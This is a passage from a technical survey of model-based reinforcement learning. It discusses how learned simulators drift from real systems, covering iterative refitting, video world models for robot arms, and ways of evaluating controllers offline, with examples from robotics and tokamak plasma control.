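Here $\hat\pi$ is the best of the $N$ controllers, $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the average training shortfall, and $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{mdl}}$ is the lowest average error of any single model in the class on the combined data. The regret $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{rgt}}$ is the extra error from committing to each simulator in advance, and it typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

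In the earlier numerical example, a coefficient of 50 for the trained controller raised the bound on the loss from 1.8 to 23.4, which was too large to be useful. With iteration, the bound is $2 \times 90 \times 0.01 = 1.8$ for the same average error of 0.01 and $c^{\pi'} = 2$, however far the trained controllers depart from the original data.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The error $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{mdl}}$ can be large. According to Ross and Bagnell, either the method finds good controllers, or no model in the class fits the combined data well and the engineer needs a better class. With one-off fitting, the engineer gets no such warning, because the simulator can have a low training error and still produce a bad controller.

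New data can also make the simulator harder to fit. The best straight line for $x^2$ has a mean squared error of 1/180 on the interval from 0 to 1, and 16/180 on the interval from 0 to 2. If the controllers keep reaching new regions, a model class that fit the first recorded data well enough may not fit the expanded data as well.

The theorem covers the best controller in the sequence, which the engineer can identify only by testing all of them, and a mixture that picks one of the $N$ controllers at random for each run. Most engineers would want to use the last controller, but for that case Ross and Bagnell must also assume that the visitation distributions converge. They don't guarantee convergence, although the last controller often did as well in their tests.

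The theorem bounds an average over rounds, so an early controller can be very bad. The engineer still has to run that controller on the real system to collect data, and the theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will be safe while it runs.

Exploration data need to make up half of the data in every round. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used expert data only in the first round. After 100 rounds of equal size, those data make up 1% of the total, and a misspecified model can fit them poorly in order to fit the data from later controllers better. The simulator may then mispredict the results of a good controller's actions, and the trained controller stops improving.

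### The helicopter tests

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The first task was to hover despite random forces and torques, with or without a one-step delay in the controls. The second was a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter flies four circles with its nose pointing at the centre.

The learned simulators were linear models, with separate coefficients for each time step in the funnel. They couldn't represent the delayed system, whose next state depends on more than the current state and action.

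The team compared fitting the simulator once with fitting it iteratively, under three exploration distributions. The first consisted of states and actions along the desired path with small noise added, the second came from an expert controller, and the third came from the same expert with noise in its controls. All methods received the same number of transitions, 100 per round for hovering and 500 for the funnel, over 50 to 100 rounds. The team repeated every test with 20 random seeds.

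Iteration beat one-off fitting on both tasks with every exploration distribution, and it learned hovering faster. In each hovering test, iteration eventually worked well with all three distributions, while one-off fitting worked well with only one. This reliability may matter more than the difference in the best scores, because an engineer usually can't tell in advance which exploration data will suit the final controller.

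In hovering, the iterative method eventually outperformed the expert. The expert's controller was based on a linear approximation of the true system around the hover state, which was less accurate in the states that the noise and delay produced. The iterative method fitted its linear model to the states that occurred. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off, as one would expect when expert data disappear from the training set.

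These results are strong evidence that the choice of data matters, since the amount was equal. They are weaker evidence about the risk of collecting data this way on a real helicopter, because the initial controller couldn't fly the funnel at all and a crash in simulation does no damage. For hovering, the team also cut training runs short when the helicopter strayed too far.

### WoVR and grasps that succeed only in simulation

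Simulators that generate video have the same problem on a larger scale. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that grasps an object in the simulator's video but misses it when it carries out the same actions in reality. The method addresses the problem in the video model, the starting points of the rollouts, and the data.

The simulator starts from Wan, a general video generator with about five billion parameters, and predicts the next frames from recent frames and the robot's planned actions. It also always receives the first frame of the run, which keeps the scene from drifting. During training, the team adds a little noise to the recent frames so the model learns to tolerate flaws in its own output. A small image classifier detects whether a predicted frame shows a completed task.

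These choices matter most in long videos. Over 512 frames, the distance between generated and real video, by a standard measure, was 73 for the full model, 77 without the added noise and 124 without the fixed first frame.

Like MBPO, WoVR starts some rollouts in the middle of a task, from real frames recorded just before the point where the initial controller tends to fail. WoVR's team chooses one such point for each task. In these rollouts, the simulator has to predict only the short, decisive part.

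Finally, Jiang and colleagues refit the simulator once. They train the first version on 1,500 trajectories from the starting controller and improve the controller inside it. They then run the improved controller to collect 1,000 more trajectories, refine the simulator with these, and continue training. MBPO and Ross and Bagnell's method refit far more often. With a single refit, people don't have to supervise and reset a robot throughout training.

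The WoVR experiments used four groups of LIBERO tasks. The starting controller, a vision-language-action model, had learned from one demonstration per task. Every other method in the comparison could use 2,500 trajectories per group from the target environment. Online training used them directly for reinforcement learning, while WMPO trained a video simulator on them once.

| Success rate | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
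|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | 63.6% | 36.4% | 48.2% | 13.8% | 40.5% |
| Online training | 66.6% | 45.2% | 52.2% | 14.6% | 44.6% |
| WMPO | 67.8% | 65.4% | 56.6% | 13.8% | 50.9% |
| WoVR | 84.2% | 80.8% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 69.5% |

With so few trajectories, training a simulator is a better use of the data than training the controller on them directly. The comparison doesn't show that simulators beat online training in general, because reinforcement learning without a simulator normally needs many more trials. When the starting controller was trained on all the demonstrations, there was less room for improvement. WoVR raised the average from 88.1% to 96.0%, while WMPO reached 92.4%.

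### How much the refit contributed

WoVR's 18.6-point lead over WMPO doesn't measure the value of new data, because the two methods differ in much more than WoVR's refit. Jiang and colleagues' ablations on the Spatial and Object tasks allow a better estimate.

| Method | Source of the simulator's data | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | none | 50.0% |
| WMPO | 2,500 trajectories, one fit | 66.6% |
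| WoVR without the refit | 1,500 from the starting controller | 75.8% |
| WoVR without the refit | 2,500 from the starting controller | 77.5% |
| WoVR without starts near failures | 1,500 from the starting controller, 1,000 from the improved one | 79.7% |
| WoVR | 1,500 from the starting controller, 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

Most of WoVR's improvement over WMPO on these tasks comes from the better video model, the starts near failures and other differences between the methods, rather than from the refit. With 2,500 trajectories and no refit, WoVR was 10.9 points ahead of WMPO. Collecting 1,000 of the 2,500 trajectories with the improved controller instead, and refitting, added another 5.0 points.

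In the same ablation, adding 1,000 trajectories from the improved controller to the first 1,500 raised success by 6.7 points, while adding 1,000 from the starting controller raised it by 1.7. This difference is expected under covariate shift, because more data from the same distribution mostly covers situations the simulator can already predict.

The training curves also support this. Before the refit, success in the simulator kept rising while success in the target environment lagged behind. The gap narrowed after the refit.

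The absolute numbers depend on the setup. In the HaWMPO comparison, WoVR with a fixed simulator reached 49.6% on the Object tasks, compared with 76% to 77% in these ablations.

Jiang and colleagues tested each controller on real robots, with 30 trials on each of three tasks per robot. On a Franka arm, which had to pick up a banana, pick up bread and open a drawer, WoVR succeeded in 80.0% of trials, WMPO in 64.5% and the starting controller in 51.1%. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, the figures were 28.9%, 18.9% and 15.5%. Chance is unlikely to explain the Franka result, but it could explain the ten-point lead over WMPO on the Piper, which is a difference of nine trials out of 90. WoVR also raised the success rate of a different starting controller on the Piper from 34.4% to 56.7%. None of these tests measured the effect of the refit separately from the rest of the method.

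### Success bias

Robot demonstrations nearly always end in success, so a simulator trained on them has many examples of a gripper closing around a cup and hardly any of one closing a centimetre to the side. When a new controller makes that mistake, the nearest recorded examples are successful grasps, so the simulator tends to show the cup rising with the gripper. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this success bias.

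Success bias is a form of covariate shift in which the simulator's errors mostly make failures look like successes, and training exploits errors of this kind. If the errors were random, they would also make some successes look like failures.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *World-VLA-Loop* that existing video models often show a task succeeding even when the actions are slightly wrong. They built a training set of successes and near misses, including failures from the robot's own controller. It contains 35,000 videos of simulated tasks, paired with the actions taken, followed by about 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task. Their simulator also learns to predict the reward from the same internal features it uses to predict the video.

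They then gave the simulator recorded actions and checked whether its video ended with the same outcome as the real run, success or failure. The table shows how often the outcomes matched in two LIBERO tasks and one set of real-robot runs.

| Simulator | LIBERO task 1 | LIBERO task 2 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Without reward prediction | 68% | 70% | 80% |
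| Without near misses | 60% | 66% | 54% |

If half of the test runs were failures, a simulator that always showed success would match 50% of them. The simulator trained without near misses did little better at matching the real robot's results, even though its videos looked convincing.

Liu, Bai and colleagues also repeated the cycle of training and data collection on a real arm. Each controller had 30 trials per task.

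| Controller | Placing a cup | Pushing a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Starting controller | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After one round | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| After two rounds | 50.0% | 53.3% |

The gain over both rounds is clear, but the second round added only four successes on each task, which could be chance. Training in the second round restarted from the starting controller, so its gain doesn't come from training the same controller for longer. It could still come from more data of any kind, since the test had no control group with the same number of extra runs collected with the starting controller.

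In the cube task, the controller from the first round exploited an error in the simulator. It had learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the simulator didn't model that movement accurately. The team added real runs of this controller to the data and refitted the simulator, and the controller trained in the refitted simulator pushed the cube more precisely. No one had to predict the exploit, because running the controller produced the examples needed to correct it.

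Adding failures to the data may not be enough by itself. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use a model that predicts image features instead of video, and train the controller to choose actions whose predicted outcome resembles success. Training this model on both successes and failures, rather than successes alone, raised the controller's success rate by only 0.3 to 1.6 points across five benchmark settings. Training it to separate each success from a similar-looking failure of the same task added another 0.6 to 2.7 points. Small differences in contact determine whether a grasp works but barely affect the average prediction error, so a model can be trained on failures and still not represent what caused them.

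On a real robot, their controller succeeded in 18.3% of 60 trials, compared with 11.7% for the alternatives. This difference of four trials is weak evidence. Their model also only provides training signals and doesn't generate rollouts, so the small gains from adding failures may not carry over to simulators like WoVR's.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) run the controller on a real arm and fine-tune a video simulator on all the runs, including failures. They also keep training the simulator on a large older dataset so that it doesn't overfit to the few new runs. The older data plays a role similar to Ross and Bagnell's exploration half. A vision-language model then picks out the simulated runs that appear successful, and the controller learns to copy these along with its successful real runs. The tasks included opening a book, scooping snacks and wiping a whiteboard.

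Success rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting controller. Simulated runs contributed 11.6 points of that gain, and real runs alone contributed the other 27.6. In a method that copies only successes, failures are used to make the simulator more accurate, because a false success in simulation would go into the controller's training data.

### Correcting the simulator with human judgements

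If nobody can run the controller again, people may still be able to recognise the simulator's worst mistakes. For example, someone who doesn't know how to solve a maze can still see that nothing should pass through its walls. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use such judgements in RENEW, where a person chooses the more realistic of two simulated transitions and the simulator learns from the choice.

Let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the log-likelihood that the simulator gives to a transition or short sequence $\sigma$. The probability that it assigns to a preference for $\sigma_0$ over $\sigma_1$ is

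$$P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0) - \ell(\sigma_1))}}.$$

Suppose the simulator gives a probability of 0.9 to passing through a wall and 0.1 to stopping in front of it. It then assigns a probability of $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$ to the correct preference, and the loss is $-\log 0.1 = 2.3$. If training reverses the two probabilities, the loss falls to 0.11.

People must be asked which run is more realistic. If they choose the run that does better at the task instead, they may prefer one that takes a short cut through a wall, and their answers will reinforce the simulator's error. RENEW also chooses starting states where an ensemble's predictions differ most, so that people spend less time on transitions that the simulator already predicts well.

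With 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%. Comparisons from uniformly chosen starting states raised it to 93.2%. In 20-by-20 mazes, RENEW raised the share from 87.9% to 94.9%, and uniform choice raised it to 93.2%, but the difference between the two methods there is within the uncertainty of the results.

Choosing the questions well can also keep the comparisons from making the simulator worse. On the puzzle game Sokoban, 100,000 comparisons from uniformly chosen states reduced the simulator's accuracy, while RENEW improved it.

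Comparisons contain much less information than real transitions, because a comparison shows only which of two predictions is better, and both may be wrong. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained simulators from scratch, they needed about a million comparisons to match 1,000 real transitions. Human judgement is therefore most attractive for correcting a few obvious errors in an otherwise good simulator when running the real system is dangerous or impossible.

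The method has also not been tested with people. A program that knew the true dynamics supplied all the answers, whereas people would make mistakes and might not notice a robot's leg slipping by a few millimetres. The tests measured prediction accuracy rather than the performance of controllers trained afterwards. Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement also misses errors that all the models share.

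### Exploring where the controller can recover

Data from the trained controller also have gaps if the controller is conservative. A penalty for uncertainty keeps it away from states that the simulator predicts badly, so its real runs contain few of those states and the simulator's predictions for them don't improve. The controller may still end up in those states when a motor responds slowly or something bumps the robot.

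*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for controllers that imitate an expert. Like Ross and Bagnell's bound for one-off fitting, its bound on the damage depends on a density ratio. This ratio compares how often states are visited during recoveries with how often they are visited in normal runs, and it is infinite if normal runs never reach some of the recovery states.

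Their method, RECON, trains two controllers in the same simulator. The main controller is conservative, and only this one goes into use. The other is an explorer that collects data. Their rewards are

$$r_{\text{main}} = D - \alpha U, \qquad r_{\text{explorer}} = D + \beta\,U\,G,$$

where $D$ measures how closely the behaviour resembles the expert's, $U$ is the ensemble's disagreement, and $G$ is recoverability, a number between 0 and 1. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 10.

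To estimate $G$, RECON runs the main controller for five steps from the last state of the explorer's simulated run. If the main controller's behaviour looks normal again by the last three steps, $G$ is high. With $D = 0.5$ and $U = 0.01$, the main controller's reward falls to 0.40. The explorer's reward rises to 0.59 if $G$ is 0.9, but only to 0.51 if $G$ is 0.1. The explorer therefore seeks uncertain states from which the main controller can return, and gains little by visiting strange states far from the task.

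During a real run of 500 steps, the explorer takes over for 15 periods of ten steps each. The comparison method, CMIL, trains the same kind of conservative controller but uses it to collect all the data. Both methods were allowed the same amount of real interaction, though the "real" environments were themselves simulations. The table gives average returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the others, over three training runs. The delayed tests added a delay that training hadn't included.

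| Task | CMIL, normal | RECON, normal | CMIL, delayed | RECON, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |
| Walker, running | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
| Opening a drawer | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Closing a tap | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% |
| Pressing a handle | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Hammering | 0% | 3% | 8% | 26% |
| U-shaped maze | 40% | 45% | 37% | 44% |
| Point maze | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

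RECON helped most with delays, where a controller often has to correct its own overshoot. In normal conditions, three of the eight tasks account for nearly all the gain. The percentages are noisy. For example, RECON closed the tap more often with the delay than without it, which is hard to explain except by chance. In tests with sudden disturbances, RECON did worse than CMIL on the drawer and hammering tasks.

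Recoverability seems necessary to the method. When Chen, Wang and colleagues removed $G$ and rewarded all uncertainty, early learning was about as good, but later performance fell, most clearly on the running and point-maze tasks. Random exploration also did worse, because it spent too little time near the states that matter for the task.

RECON's weakness is that it uses the simulator to estimate recoverability in states selected because the simulator's predictions there are uncertain. The estimates correlated strongly with recoveries in the target environment, but Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates need to become more reliable far from the data. On a real machine, a wrong estimate could send the explorer into a state from which neither controller can return.

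## Testing a controller trained in a learned simulator

Before a new controller runs on a real machine, even just to collect data, the engineer needs an estimate of how well it will do. The easiest estimate is its score in the simulator it was trained in. That score is usually too high, because training favours controllers that gain from the simulator's errors. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise in the score but not this bias.

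The bias also distorts comparisons between training methods. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues compared 13 ways of training a controller for plasma rotation in the DIII-D tokamak. Machine time was too scarce to test all 13 on the real machine, so they tested every controller in the ensemble of learned simulators that had also supplied rollouts for training. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method with no penalty for uncertainty, had the lowest tracking error at 29.5, compared with 33.0 for MOBILE and 84.6 for MOPO, which both penalize uncertainty. They concluded that conservative penalties made the controllers too cautious, and chose PPO for the real machine.

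A penalty protects against differences between the simulator and the machine, but this test contained hardly any. The test could therefore show how much the penalty reduces performance, but not how much it helps when the simulator is wrong. The test rollouts did differ from the training rollouts by averaging the predictions of all the simulators instead of using only one, but averaging does not remove errors that the simulators share.

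### Accurate predictions and wrong rankings

An engineer might instead check the simulator by measuring its prediction error on held-out recordings, but a lower error does not necessarily lead to a controller with a higher reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) named this problem "objective mismatch", because engineers fit the simulator to predict accurately but use it to find a controller with a high reward.

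Suppose a robot pushes a cup across a table that ends after 40 centimetres. The reward is the distance the cup travels, or zero if it falls off. One controller pushes gently and the other pushes hard.

| | Gentle push | Hard push | Better controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real table | 30 cm, reward 30 | 42 cm, reward 0 | Gentle |
| Simulator A | 33 cm, reward 33 | 42 cm, reward 0 | Gentle |
| Simulator B | 30 cm, reward 30 | 39 cm, reward 39 | Hard |

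If the held-out recordings contain equal numbers of gentle and hard pushes, each simulator is wrong by 3 centimetres on half of them, so their average errors are equal. But only simulator A ranks the controllers correctly. If 90% of the recorded pushes are gentle, the mean squared error is 8.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The engineer would then choose B, and the controller that looks best in B pushes the cup off the table.

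The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same effect in simulators that predict images. A model with limited capacity may accurately predict the background, which fills most of the picture, but not a small moving object that matters for control. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the research on this problem and reports that prediction accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the controller's actions.

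### A second simulator

Testing a controller in a simulator that wasn't used to train it removes the direct bias. Sonker and colleagues did this for their later tokamak controllers, using the transformer they had built for the purpose. The table gives the returns on the rotation task over 43 shots with 30 runs each. Values closer to zero are better.

| What the controller uses | Simulators used in training | Transformer |
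|---|---|---|
| Current measurements only | −383 | −372 |
| The last ten steps | −375 | −469 |
| A memory learned during control training | −362 | −441 |
| Current measurements and the time | −316 | −418 |
| A memory learned by predicting the plasma | −299 | −345 |

The controller that uses only current measurements came last in the training simulators but second in the transformer, where only the controller with a memory learned by predicting the plasma beat it. The transformer results therefore support using that memory, but not the broader conclusion an engineer would have drawn from the training simulators alone, that any information about the past helps. The controller with the learned memory also came first in both tests on the temperature task.

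Checking a controller in a second learned simulator assumes that the two simulators make different errors. Using a different network design makes this more likely, but models fitted to the same archive lack data in the same regions. If their predictions for a controller differ, at least one simulator is wrong, but matching predictions are only weak evidence of accuracy in regions with hardly any data.

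The test also has to reproduce the measurements that the controller will receive. The best rotation controller scored −299 in the training simulators when it received smooth profiles. When the test imitated the noisy estimates of a live shot, the score fell to −1,032, a drop that a test with only smooth profiles would have missed. Training with the imitated estimates raised the score to −405.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) uses a model fitted to DIII-D shots, in place of the machine, both to generate training data and to test controllers. This allows a fair comparison of training methods on a plasma-like problem, but it can't show how much the model's errors would reduce a controller's performance on DIII-D.

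### Estimates from recorded runs

Importance sampling estimates a controller's return without a simulator. It reweights each recorded run by how much more likely the new controller $\pi$ was to choose that run's actions than the behaviour policy $\beta$:

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\beta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right)G_i,$$

where $G_i$ is the return of run $i$. The unknown transition probabilities are the same for both controllers and cancel. The estimate is correct on average if the engineer knows the probabilities under $\beta$ and if $\beta$ sometimes takes every action that $\pi$ would take.

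This method works poorly for long runs because the weight is a product of one factor per step. Suppose $\beta$ chooses between two actions at random and $\pi$ prefers one of them 90% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. For runs of five steps, 20,000 recorded runs contain about as much information as 1,700 runs of the new controller. For runs of 20 steps, they contain about as much as one run, and tokamak shots last more than 200 steps.

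Doubly robust estimates start from a model's prediction and use the recorded data to correct it. For a task of one step,

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(s_i,\pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\beta(a_i\mid s_i)}\left(r_i - \hat r(s_i,a_i)\right)\right],$$

where $\hat r(s_i,\pi)$ is the reward that the model predicts for the new controller. Suppose the new controller always goes right, the behaviour policy did so 10% of the time, and the model predicts a reward of 8 when the true reward is 5. The recorded steps to the right have a weight of 10, and the estimate is $8 + 0.1 \times 10 \times (5-8) = 5$, which is correct. If the engineer wrongly believes that the behaviour policy went right 20% of the time, the weight is 5 and the estimate is 6.5. But if the model's prediction had been right, the correction would have been zero whatever the weight. The method therefore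 needs only one of its two ingredients to be right. If nobody ever went right, there is nothing to correct the model with, and the estimate stays at 8.

Early tests of offline evaluation had mixed results. *NeoRL* (2021), which introduced the benchmark of that name, found that existing evaluation methods chose controllers hardly better than those picked at random. It still recommends testing controllers on unseen data or in a learned simulator before deployment.

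*Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) reported strong results with an autoregressive simulator, which predicts the numbers in the next state one at a time and bases each prediction on the earlier ones. An ordinary model often draws these numbers independently, so it can combine a knee angle and a foot height that a robot could never have at the same time. Better simulators can evidently improve offline estimates, but this doesn't overturn NeoRL's result, because NeoRL's narrow recordings are a harder case.

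### Choosing the penalty and the rollout length

The return in the training simulator can't be used to choose the size $\lambda$ of an uncertainty penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the controller is trained to maximise exactly this return, so if training works perfectly, no other $\lambda$ can give a higher one. Subtracting the penalty from the return doesn't help, because the best achievable penalised return also falls as $\lambda$ grows.

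Choosing settings without real scores cost RAMBO about 3 points on D4RL and Lu and colleagues' version of MOPO about 16.

The critic's values are a partial check on the rollout length. Impossibly high values suggest that rollouts are too short or that the critic has failed in some other way. The engineer can also run the finished controller for the full task in a second simulator and compare the return with the critic's estimate. A large gap shows that something is wrong, but not whether the error is in the critic or in one of the simulators.

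In the rotation study, Sonker and colleagues added noise to the controller's inputs during training and increased it until performance in their test environment began to drop. An engineer could set the penalty in a similar way, raising $\lambda$ until the score in a second simulator starts to fall. This won't find the best penalty, but it gives some protection with little expected loss of performance. The second simulator may still lack a danger that the recordings don't contain, so it is worth using scarce real trials to make the final choice between a few settings.

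### What a small real trial can settle

Real trials are the only test that doesn't depend on a model of the machine or the behaviour policy, but their results apply to later use only if the conditions are similar. With few trials, the uncertainty is large. Eight successes in ten, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Distinguishing a controller that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time with reasonable reliability takes about 290 trials of each. After thirty trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be almost 10%.

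*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials of OpenVLA, a widely used vision-language-action controller. Automation can reduce this work. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains a controller in a video simulator and tests it on AutoEval, a facility with two real robot arms where a separate controller resets the scene after each trial.

### Video simulators compared with real robots

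Several groups have tested whether video simulators can replace most real trials. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict four camera views from a robot's planned movements. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The main test covered eight versions of a controller on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched the eight-second videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

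The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects or backgrounds, and recreated the edited scenes in the real world. For the best controller, the simulator correctly predicted that performance would fall least with extra objects on the table, more with a new background, and most with a new object to handle. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but over only a handful of conditions. When the task involved a new object, all the controllers did badly and the simulator was less able to distinguish between them. It also simulated contact and small objects less reliably, and in one video an object spontaneously appeared while the gripper was touching another.

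Quevedo, Liang and Yang's *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) gives the clearest example of covariate shift in such a test. They used the LIBERO software in place of a real robot and trained their video simulator partly on OpenVLA's runs in LIBERO. They then tested OpenVLA with and without random noise added to its actions.

| Controller and tasks | True success | Success in the video simulator |
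|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 47% | 16% |
| With noise of 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The simulator underestimated the familiar controller, OpenVLA without added noise, and overestimated every noisy version. Quevedo and colleagues note that it still ranked the noisy versions correctly among themselves, but it didn't rank them correctly against the original. OpenVLA without noise actually succeeds about two thirds of the time but averages 42% in the simulator, where the version with the least noise, which actually fails nearly every time, scores at least as well. The noisy version's score has a standard error of 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the test still couldn't distinguish a fairly good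 controller from one that hardly ever works.

The later version of this work, *WorldGym*, reports a high correlation between success in the simulator and success on real robots. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) repeated the WorldGym test with new video simulators (Yang worked on both projects). They ran three controllers on 17 tasks in five simulators and compared the results with published success rates from real robots. Over the 51 controller-task pairs, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 across the simulators. For the controller RT-1-X alone, it never exceeded 0.24.

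To reduce computation, the team generated each frame in two refinement steps instead of ten. Three of the five simulators then ranked the controller Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order, and their correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.21. The two that kept the right order used a compressed image representation that the team had trained with an extra objective linking each frame to the next.

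Scardecchia and Yang also found a case of objective mismatch. Giving the image decoder access to an earlier frame reduced the pixel error on unfamiliar robot setups by 13%, but the correlation with real success went from 0.51 to 0.49. The vision-language model that judged the videos also introduced error. Its labels matched human labels on 42 of 48 recordings of real robots, and all six mistakes were failures labeled as successes.

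Other groups report much higher correlations. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight controllers' results in 4,188 simulated runs and their results on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real trials. *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation*, in which the company Runway tests its own simulator, reports 0.95, also for eight controllers. With only eight, a measured correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.99.

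A high correlation can also come mostly from the best and worst controllers. Runway found that simulated runs ranked those two correctly but swapped the order of some of the six in between, which had similar success rates. An engineer choosing between several penalty settings or training checkpoints has to compare similar controllers, which is harder.

Good-looking video is a poor guide to a simulator's value as a test. Ma and colleagues had people score simulated runs mainly on whether they ended like the matching real ones, and compared these scores with automatic quality measures. The runs were long episodes chained together from 324,000 short segments submitted by more than 100 teams. Background stability correlated at −0.45 with the human scores, because a simulator can keep the background stable by showing a still picture and ignoring the robot's actions. Consistency of the main objects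 correlated at 0.88, partly because the human scores also gave credit for visual quality. Some simulators that produced convincing short clips drifted badly over 40 seconds, so short clips are not an adequate test for long tasks.

The Veo and WorldGym comparisons used controllers trained mainly on demonstrations, so the controllers had no opportunity to exploit the simulator that tested them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an artefact. The high correlations therefore don't carry over to a controller trained inside the same simulator, such as the one in the previous section that learned to move in front of a cube instead of pushing it.

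### Controllers on real plants

The PPO controller from the rotation study ran on DIII-D for one shot. The simulators it was trained in were learned from about 18,000 past shots. When the target rotation dropped at three seconds, the controller reduced the torque and injected more gas, and the plasma slowed as intended. The rotation followed changes in the target, but with a steady offset. Later, the rotation near the plasma's core jumped for reasons Sonker and colleagues couldn't identify, then returned towards the target without any action by the controller.

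The controller followed its targets much more closely in a simulated version of the experiment than in the live one. Sonker and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the noisy live measurements, which the simulation replaced with smooth ones. The simulation also had no delays in the heating and gas systems.

The newer controllers, which trained on imitations of the live measurements, had one shot each. Sonker and colleagues measured these errors over two and a half seconds of control:

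| | Rotation | Electron temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Average target | 139.5 km/s | 1.40 keV |
| Root mean squared error | 27.4 km/s | 0.72 keV |
| Error relative to the target | 20% | 52% |
| Average offset | +10.1 km/s | +0.56 keV |

The temperature was already rising steeply when the controller took over, and it stayed above the target. The average offset accounts for about 60% of the squared error on that shot, compared with 14% for rotation. The simulated results are returns that also include penalties for pressure changes and persistent errors, so they provide no predicted tracking error for comparison. Sonker and colleagues describe the shots as demonstrations, not as statistical evidence of an improvement. No other controller ran under the same conditions, so the shots show that the method can work on the machine but not that it beats the alternatives.

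Controllers can be used for longer in power plants. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) fitted a simulator of combustion to the operating logs of coal-fired plants and trained a controller offline, subject to operating constraints. They deployed the system in four large plants in China and report that it improved combustion efficiency. Efficiency also depends on the load and the quality of the coal, so convincing evidence of the controller's effect requires a comparison with the usual operators under similar conditions. GALILEO's food-delivery trial included a similar comparison.
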